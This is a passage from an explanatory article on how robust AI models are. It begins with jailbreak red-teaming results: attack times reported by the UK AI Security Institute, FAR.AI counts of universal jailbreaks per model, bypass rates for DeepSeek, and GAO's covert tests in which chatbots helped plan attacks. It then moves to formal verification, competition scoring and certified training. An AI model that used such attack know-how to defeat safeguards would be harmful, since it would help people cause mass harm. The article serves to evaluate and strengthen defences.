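Image researchers have fairly reliable attacks that need little computation, such as PGD, but no automated attack on text is as dependable. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A language-model defence that survives an automated attack therefore still needs testing by skilled people. Automated graders can also make an attack look more successful than it was, so the team checked every success by hand.

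### Independent tests of deployed models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests commercial models, often in cooperation with their developers. Davies, who leads its red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried. One model had taken about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, but another released six months later had taken over seven hours.

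Davies reported that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others five hours. He attributed the gains mainly to targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers, rather than to more capable models. In a public competition, differences in models' capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

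Attackers have also improved. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it said generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

FAR.AI compared four leading models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team built attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives,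 and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, up to 0.3% of the whole pool could still be, or some 300,000 jailbreaks. For this reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the test a floor, "not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The zeros therefore show resistance to a broad set of fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider testing with fixed attacks insufficient on its own. The other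 two models' failures are more conclusive because simple attacks were enough.

Another FAR.AI test found much weaker protection. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It tried to plan a bombing with two of the chatbots and an attack on the electrical grid with the other two. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four at first refused requests or activated other safeguards, but each gave usable information within 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

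This is consistent with FAR.AI's zeros, because GAO needed enough help for one plan, which its investigators completed with outside sources and their own experience, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked across most of a domain. GAO also ran too few trials to compare the chatbots, and it did not measure whether they were more useful than an ordinary internet search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals and safer answers, though GAO did not verify this.

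### What delay is worth

This record can be read as a failure of the defences, because a worst-case guarantee allows no exceptions and determined attackers have found a way past every defence they have tested thoroughly. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods and thinks the field is a long way from solving the problem.

The other reading is that layered defences have made attacks much slower, more expensive and more dependent on skill. AISI's figures show this most directly, because the time the same team needed rose from minutes to hours. FAR.AI's costs differ by a factor of more than 200 between the weakest and strongest models. Both readings are accurate, but the first is about whether a successful attack exists, and the second is about how many people could find one.

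Hours of failed attempts can deter casual attackers and give a company time to notice determined ones, but the extra time helps only if the company acts quickly. In GAO's test, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended.

The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what an attacker gains from it. "New framework grades AI jailbreaks", an article in *Tom's Hardware*, describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. The scale scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A jailbreak scores 0 for added capability if the attacker could do as well with existing tools.

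Slowing attackers down protects much less once someone publishes a working jailbreak, because others can copy it. If one model refuses a request, an attacker can also try a weaker one. When developers release a model's weights, as DeepSeek does, attackers can run the model without any outside classifier and retrain it to stop refusing.

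## Proving that no failing input exists

When an attack fails, the attacker may have missed an input that would have worked. Formal verification can rule this out for a stated set of inputs. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove that the specification holds for every allowed input or to find a counterexample. If it does neither, it returns "unknown". A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because it computes with ranges of values instead of single points.

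### Three bounds for a small network

The two-input network m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 fails when m is below 0. An attack that can change each input by up to ε = 0.9 from the point (1, 1) finds a failure at (0.1, 0.1). Suppose instead that the adversary can change each input by at most 0.5, so both lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Proving the network safe for these inputs requires a nonnegative lower bound on m.

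*Interval bounds* track the lowest and highest value each quantity could take:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and the first ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU gives between 0 and 1.
- m is therefore at least 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4.

This result doesn't establish whether a failing input exists, because m could reach −0.4 only if x₁ were 0.5 in the first ReLU and 1.5 in the second. As in Christiano's x − x example, the method allows for an imaginary adversary who can choose a different value for the same input each time it is used.

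A *linear relaxation* keeps the inputs in the formula. The first ReLU always receives a positive number, so it equals x₁ + x₂. The second receives z = x₁ − x₂, which can have either sign. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. Putting this line in place of the second ReLU gives

m ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − 0.4 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.9.

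The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.5, where it equals 0.1. So m is positive throughout the box, and the network is safe.

*Splitting* removes the approximation. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU equals x₁ − x₂ and m is 2x₂ − 0.4. If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and m is x₁ + x₂ − 0.4. Neither expression falls below 0.6 in the box, and m equals 0.6 at (0.5, 0.5), so 0.6 is the exact minimum.

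The same steps work for any ε up to 1:

| Method | Lower bound on m | Bound at ε = 0.5 | Largest ε proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.6 − 4ε | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.6 − 3ε | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Splitting | 1.6 − 2ε | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The true limit is ε = 0.8, because m is negative at the corner (1 − ε, 1 − ε) when ε is larger. At ε = 0.7, the network is safe but a linear relaxation alone cannot prove it.

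All three methods are *sound*, which means they never report a false property as proved. Only splitting is also *complete*, which means it settles every query if given enough time. An incomplete method may return "unknown" even when the network is safe. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers describe their verifier as sound, because its output ranges always contain every value the network can produce, and as complete on ReLU networks, because it eventually answers yes or no to every query.

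### Bound propagation in larger networks

Interval bounds and linear relaxations are both forms of *bound propagation*, in which a verifier computes limits layer by layer on the values inside a network. The standard linear method is CROWN, which other researchers developed independently as DeepPoly. As LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain, it works backwards from the output:

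1. Run interval bounds forward through the network. A ReLU is *stable* if its input keeps the same sign over the whole box, and *unstable* if the sign can change.
2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, one that never falls below it and one that never rises above it. Stable ReLUs need no approximation.
3. Write the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then in terms of the layer before that, and continue until only the inputs remain. At each unstable ReLU, the sign of its coefficient determines which line to use. In the small network, the second ReLU has a coefficient of −1, so a lower bound on m needs the upper line.
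4. Set each input to whichever end of its range gives the lowest result.

The lines fit the ReLU more closely when its input range is narrow. CROWN therefore first applies the same backward procedure to the hidden layers, to replace the loose intervals from step 1. Narrower ranges also leave fewer ReLUs unstable.

The upper line is fixed, but the lower one can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1. The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 has a minimum of 0 when x lies between −1 and 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound is −0.5, but with α = 0.5 the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule, whereas a later version, α-CROWN, improves them by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and the result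 is still sound.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each separately. It drops every case in which the bound rules out failure and splits the rest again, until no cases remain or it finds a counterexample. Researchers call this *branch and bound*. The small network needed only one split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

A verifier can also divide the box of inputs. With ε = 0.5, cutting the range of x₁ in half at 1 makes interval bounds succeed. In the left half, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5. In the right half, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 1. In both halves, m is at least 0.1. Cutting the range of x₂ instead leaves the bound for the lower half at −0.4, so the verifier would have to keep cutting. A good rule for choosing cuts can therefore save a lot of computation.

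Dividing the box is practical for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, because its networks have five inputs, so halving every range gives 32 smaller boxes. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers usually divide image problems on unstable ReLUs instead. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines α-CROWN with this kind of splitting. The β refers to a method of using the condition that defines each case, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, when computing the bounds for that case.

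Reluplex, the 2017 program that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, also uses case splitting, but it extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure. The verifier uses the solver to search for a counterexample, treating the input b and output f of each ReLU as separate variables. At first it requires only linear conditions, such as f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b.

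For the small network with ε = 0.5, the solver might propose inputs of (0.5, 0.5) and an output of 1 from the second ReLU, which makes m equal to −0.4. But the second ReLU's input is 0 in this proposal, so its output should also be 0, and the proposal is not a real counterexample. The verifier splits the query into one case where that ReLU passes its input on and another where it outputs 0. The solver finds both cases impossible, which proves the property. If a proposal satisfies every ReLU, it is a real counterexample and the search ends. Reluplex first tries to repair a ReLU whose values don't match, and splits only when repeated repairs fail.

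Most current verifiers combine these ideas. NeuralSAT uses bound propagation within a search method borrowed from logic solvers, and α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to an optimisation solver.

### Why no method is fast on every network

A network with n unstable ReLUs can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so if all were unstable there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Better algorithms avoid checking most cases in practice, but probably no algorithm can do so for every network, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete.

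A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to the class NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. This problem belongs to NP because a correct solution can be checked quickly, by running the network on the counterexample. To prove that it is at least as hard as the others, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be that hard into a question about a network.

One such problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which has three parts, such as "a or b or not c". SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, turns problems of this kind into networks. A network of the same size as the benchmark's can work as follows:

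- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- For the clause "a or b or not c", a hidden unit computes ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise.
- For each variable x, two more units give ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The network adds up the clause results in one total and the variable results in another. An input that makes both totals zero is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that could quickly decide, for every network, whether such an input exists could also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this.

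The result is about the hardest networks, and the ones people train may be easier to verify. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but a proof that none exists may have to list an enormous number of cases.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 was the seventh annual contest between verifiers. Its main track had 13 entrants, up from seven the year before, and 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that each correct answer earned 10 points, each wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. The organisers then rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier got 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

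| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck came second, although an AI system wrote its code. Two researchers at Stony Brook University, one of whom co-authored the competition report, produced it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines several established techniques with a branch-and-bound method that its developers say may be new.

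SuperSimple came ninth, but its deliberately basic design makes it a useful comparison. It runs projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if those fail. Without splitting, and on a machine without a graphics processor, it found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The more elaborate methods evidently matter much more for proving safety than for finding failures.

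Progress since 2017 is clearest on ACAS Xu. The first attempts at its 186 queries took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three verifiers settled all of them, proving 139 properties and finding 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, including graphics processors.

On the sentence benchmark safeNLP, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries and found counterexamples to 662 of them. The embedding gap makes it uncertain how many of these counterexamples correspond to messages a user could type.

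### What the largest cases test

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, is the largest network whose queries the competition report describes. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in this benchmark, with time limits averaging 20 minutes per property. Some properties let the adversary change a single pixel, and others all 150,528 values in the image. The report does not give how large the permitted changes are, so the result doesn't show how much distortion the classifier can withstand.

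The number of weights in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. A small change to one pixel may leave nearly every ReLU stable, so the verifier has little to approximate and few cases to consider. Larger changes make more ReLUs unstable. Proving a property of VGG16 can therefore be easier than proving one of a much smaller network whose inputs are allowed to vary more.

The vision transformer benchmark illustrates this. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain operations such as products of computed values, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The benchmark's two networks have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, while large language models have billions. They classify 32-by-32 images with about 60% accuracy, and the adversary may change each colour value by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the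 200 properties with a limit of 100 seconds per query. Its developers also designed the benchmark, and they left out queries that an early linear method could easily prove, so the figure understates how often verification would succeed on ordinary images.

The competition's traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties for these networks, and no verifier proved any of the other nine.

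### How a proof can be wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 answers in the main track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate produced 955 of them, and its developer attributed its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. Seven other verifiers produced the remaining 180. The count does not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so the rate of false proofs, the more dangerous error, cannot be calculated from it.

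The winner, α,β-CROWN, received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, a set of queries in which the designers hid some counterexamples where ordinary attacks would be unlikely to find them. That penalty kept it from placing first on the benchmark. NeuralSAT received eight penalties there and 86 on safeNLP.

Elsewhere, false proofs can go unnoticed. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They check every counterexample by running it through the network, but they accept a claim of proof unless another verifier produces a counterexample. The developers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed nearly every query for which a strong attack could find a counterexample. Act, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. Its answers may all be correct, but a program that always returned "proved" without analysing the network would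 have given the same ones. The report warns that this benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

The scoring can also reward guesses. With 10 points for a right answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, a verifier gains points on average by answering whenever it is more than about 94% likely to be right. The verifier SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", but they still earned SobolBox credit for 204 proved properties and full marks on two benchmarks.

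*Floating-point arithmetic*, in which computers round after each step, can make a proof wrong even when the verifier's method is correct. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input, so a verifier could prove that inputs between 0.5 and 1 give an output of at least 0.5. In the common 32-bit format, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the output is 0, so the proof does not hold for the program that people run.

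Verifiers round their own calculations too. LeCates and Wu say that the guarantees of their verifier, Luna, hold only "modulo floating-point rounding", and that current leading tools have the same limitation. A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors only make the bounds looser. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but make no such claim for graphics processors. Isac and colleagues warn that someone could exploit rounding errors to make a verifier accept a false property.

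Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier contests accepted inputs that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside those limits, and both could be right. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output for that input misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise verifiers that claimed a proof.

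### Proofs that another program can check

People can reduce their dependence on a large verifier by having it output a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a small, trusted program can check. For a solver that splits on ReLUs, the certificate is a tree in which each branching point records a split and each leaf contains evidence that its case is impossible.

The certificate for the small network with ε = 0.5 needs one split and two leaves. If x₁ ≥ x₂, a failure requires 2x₂ < 0.4. But x₂ ≥ 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 2x₂ ≥ 1, a contradiction. The leaf only has to store the multiplier, 2. If x₁ < x₂, a failure requires x₁ + x₂ < 0.4, but adding x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so the multipliers are 1 and 1. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for any set of linear conditions that cannot all hold. The checker can therefore verify the certificate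 without searching, by multiplying, adding and confirming that the tree covers every case.

Certificates for real networks can be extremely large. Besides the tree, they store intermediate facts that the verifier deduced, for example that a ReLU's input is at most 5 because its output is. Many of these facts are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues start from the contradiction at each leaf, trace which facts it depends on and delete the others. Depending on the benchmark, their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut the time to check them by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

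Only a few verifiers can produce certificates so far. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring certificates in the competition, which would expose both false proofs and lucky guesses. Users would still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network into equations. A certificate based on exact arithmetic also doesn't show that the network behaves the same way when its calculations are rounded.

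### A claimed limit on every verifier

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a million random bits almost certainly require a program nearly as long as the string itself.

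Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy it should follow as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies. He proves that, once n is large enough, a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n", where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. If it could, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement and print its x. This program has to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly the logarithm of n, which is less than n when n is large. The program would therefore print a string that, according to the proof, no program that short can print.

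The theorem is correct and closely follows a result Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The theorem rules out proving compliance and high complexity together, and the difficulty may lie entirely in proving the complexity. Suppose a policy requires the output to be 0, and the system outputs 0 when given a million random bits. Checking the output proves compliance, even though nobody can prove that the bits are random.

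The argument also concerns single cases, each an input with its output, while a neural network verifier has to cover every input in a set. For ReLU networks with linear specifications, complete methods can in principle settle every such query, however complex the network. As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output. But his definition of a verifier already allows a separate proof for each case, so a compliant case that the verifier could not certify would have no proof to attach.

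The kind of limit he describes exists for some other systems. Bollig's lecture notes cover an undecidability result for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and can run for any number of steps. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some input sequence produces a given kind of result. If a sound verifier could prove every safe recurrent network safe, running it alongside a search through all possible sequences would decide every case, which is impossible. Any sound verifier must therefore leave some safe recurrent networks unproved. The ReLU networks in the competition have a fixed number of layers and inputs, so their practical limit is computing time.

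## Guarantees for networks too large to check exactly

Exact verification becomes too slow long before networks reach the size of a language model. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer classifier on the small images of CIFAR-10, with image changes of up to ε = 8/255. The classifier still labeled 41.62% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. A complete verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, did not prove the network robust on any of 500 images.

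Researchers who still want a guarantee must accept a less accurate network or a weaker guarantee. They can train a network that is easier to verify, but it will be less accurate. They can classify many noisy copies of each input, which gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. For a language model, they can bound the probability of a bad response to one prompt, but the bound doesn't cover any other prompt.

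### Training with bounds

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point an attack finds, but the true worst loss may be higher. *Certified training* instead lowers an upper bound on the true worst loss. At each training step, bound propagation gives a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds each other label's score anywhere in the box around an image. Developers compute the loss from these lower bounds and adjust the weights to reduce it. If all the lower bounds end up positive, the network provably gives the correct label everywhere in the box.

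Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds for this in 2018. To see the effect, take the two-input network again, with an adjustable weight w on its second part:

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − w · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4.

For inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the interval bound on m is 1 − w − 0.4, or 0.6 − w. At the original setting, w = 1, the bound is −0.4, which is too low to prove the network safe. If training lowers w to 0.5, the bound rises to 0.1, and interval bounds alone prove the network safe. The true minimum is 0.6 at both settings, so training has made the network easier to verify but no safer. It has also made the network less accurate elsewhere: at (3, 0.1), where the output should be negative, the original network gives −0.2 and the new one gives 1.25.

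De Palma notes that the loosest bounds have worked better for training than tighter ones, because the loss they produce is smoother. Newer methods lose less accuracy by combining bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α) times the loss at an adversarial example plus α times the loss from interval bounds, so α = 0 is adversarial training and α = 1 is pure interval training. CC-IBP mixes the leads before computing the loss. In the original small network, an attack finds a minimum of 0.6 and the interval bound is −0.4, so α = 0.1 gives a mixed value of 0.5. SABR computes interval bounds on a smaller box that contains the adversarial example.

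The resulting networks are more accurate, but they need a stronger verifier afterwards. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A network trained purely on interval bounds had an ordinary accuracy of 67.35% and classified 57.50% of images correctly under attack. CROWN, a verifier that does no splitting, proved robustness for 53.21%. An MTL-IBP network had an ordinary accuracy of 80.04% and classified 68.76% correctly under attack, but CROWN proved robustness for only 50.09%.

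*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. It is a lower bound on the share that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks from a competition benchmark, all trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and was tested on 10,000 images per network.

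| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

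Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 remained unsettled. Adding the unsettled share to the certified share gives an upper limit on the share of images on which a network is robust. At ε = 2/255, the standard network is robust on 66.04% to 72.62% of images, and the wide one on 60.28% to 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to determine whether it is. The benchmark's designers argue that verification time is becoming a major obstacle to better certified networks.

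### Why proof lags behind attack results

The top network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about twice the best certified accuracy in the table for that radius. The two figures come from different networks, and the RobustBench one was trained on far more images, so the 38-point gap doesn't mean that attackers will eventually find failures on that share of images.

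It is fairer to compare both figures for the same network. De Palma trained networks for provability six times at ε = 8/255. On average, 36.40% of their answers survived AutoAttack and the verifier proved 35.05% robust, so the true figure lies between these two, which are less than 1.5 points apart. Most of the difference from the RobustBench leader must therefore come from the networks themselves. Training for provability makes networks much less accurate, and ordinary accuracy here was only 55.18%.

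The true robust accuracy of De Palma's adversarially trained network could be anywhere between the verifier's 0.0% and the 41.62% measured under attack. The verifier's figure means that it ran out of time or that attacks succeeded, and the attack figure could fall if someone finds a better attack. *Certified accuracy* can't fall in this way unless the verifier has a bug or rounding errors invalidate its proofs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both figures for its networks and notes that AutoAttack accuracy can never be lower than certified accuracy.

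De Palma's own improvement uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network trains on bounds, with an extra loss term that pulls its internal features toward the teacher's. At ε = 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy did not clearly change.

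De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. *Lipschitz networks* do better there. Their designers restrict the layers so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the correct label leads by 0.1, an adversary who changes each input value by at most 0.04 can lower its score by at most 0.04 and raise another by at most 0.04. The lead shrinks by at most 0.08, so the correct label still wins. The proof takes a single run of the network, but the restriction limits what the network can learn.

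### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's weights. It turns any classifier f into a new, *smoothed* classifier. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise changes each pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f.

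Suppose f gives label A to a share pA of all possible noisy copies of x, and gives no other label to more than a share pB. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier still returns A after any change to x with length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of draws fall below 1.28. The radius follows from these steps:

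1. A change of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, which is r/σ standard deviations.
2. The proof assumes nothing about where f returns A, except that the region contains a share pA of the original cloud. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight out of that region. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from the cloud's original centre.
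3. After the change, the centre is r/σ standard deviations nearer the boundary, so A keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
4. By the same reasoning, any other label has a share of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
5. A is sure to stay ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ. Solving for r gives R.

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. At that distance, A's guaranteed share has fallen from 90% to 50%, and another label could have the other 50%.

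The guarantee is statistical because nobody can run f on every possible noisy copy. A tester has to estimate pA from a sample and use a lower confidence limit. If 1,000 noisy copies all get label A, the tester can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all get label A, the radius rises only to 0.95. A tester who certifies 10,000 images at this confidence level should expect up to ten wrong certificates.

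The guarantee also measures changes differently from the earlier ones. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the proof depends only on the straight-line length of a change, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.32. That radius covers changes to every value only up to about 1.5/255. But it covers a change to a single value of up to 0.32, or about 82/255, far more than a box with ε = 8/255 allows.

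*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports results for smoothed classifiers and a new design called HyCAS. On CIFAR-10, HyCAS has 85.4% ordinary accuracy and 44.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs, its certified accuracy is 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. For an image with 150,528 values, that radius covers changes of up to about 1/255 in every value. De Palma's best result at 1/255, on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, is 14.12%. The images differ and HyCAS's guarantee may be of a weaker kind, but the comparison suggests why people use noise for larger images.

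One of the HyCAS figures is a certified accuracy of 8.52% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. By the formula above, that radius requires f to give other labels to fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹⁵, and confirming this would take about 10¹⁶ samples. The figure must therefore rest on some argument beyond the basic method.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same pA, but it also makes images harder to recognise, so pA tends to fall. Developers therefore have to trade off accuracy against larger radii. They also need to run f many times for every decision, which would take a lot of computation for a large model.

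### Why transformers are hard to prove safe

Transformers, including language models, are hard to verify mainly because of their *attention* layers. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token it may use, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 using a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average of values computed from those tokens. Softmax makes each weight proportional to e raised to its score, so changing one score changes every weight.

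In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) give a quick way to calculate the lowest possible weighted average when a verifier has only a separate range for each score. They prove that the minimum occurs when the tokens with the smallest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest, so for K tokens the verifier has to check only K + 1 combinations instead of 2ᴷ. Suppose three tokens have values 0, 2 and 3, and e raised to each score lies between 1 and 2. Setting none, one, two or all three scores to their highest, starting with the token with the smallest value, gives averages of 1.67, 1.25, 1.40 and 1.67, so the minimum is 1.25.

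This made a large difference on easy problems. For small attention models that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, with ε = 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. For all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. No method can get a better bound from separate score ranges, so further progress requires information about how the scores vary together.

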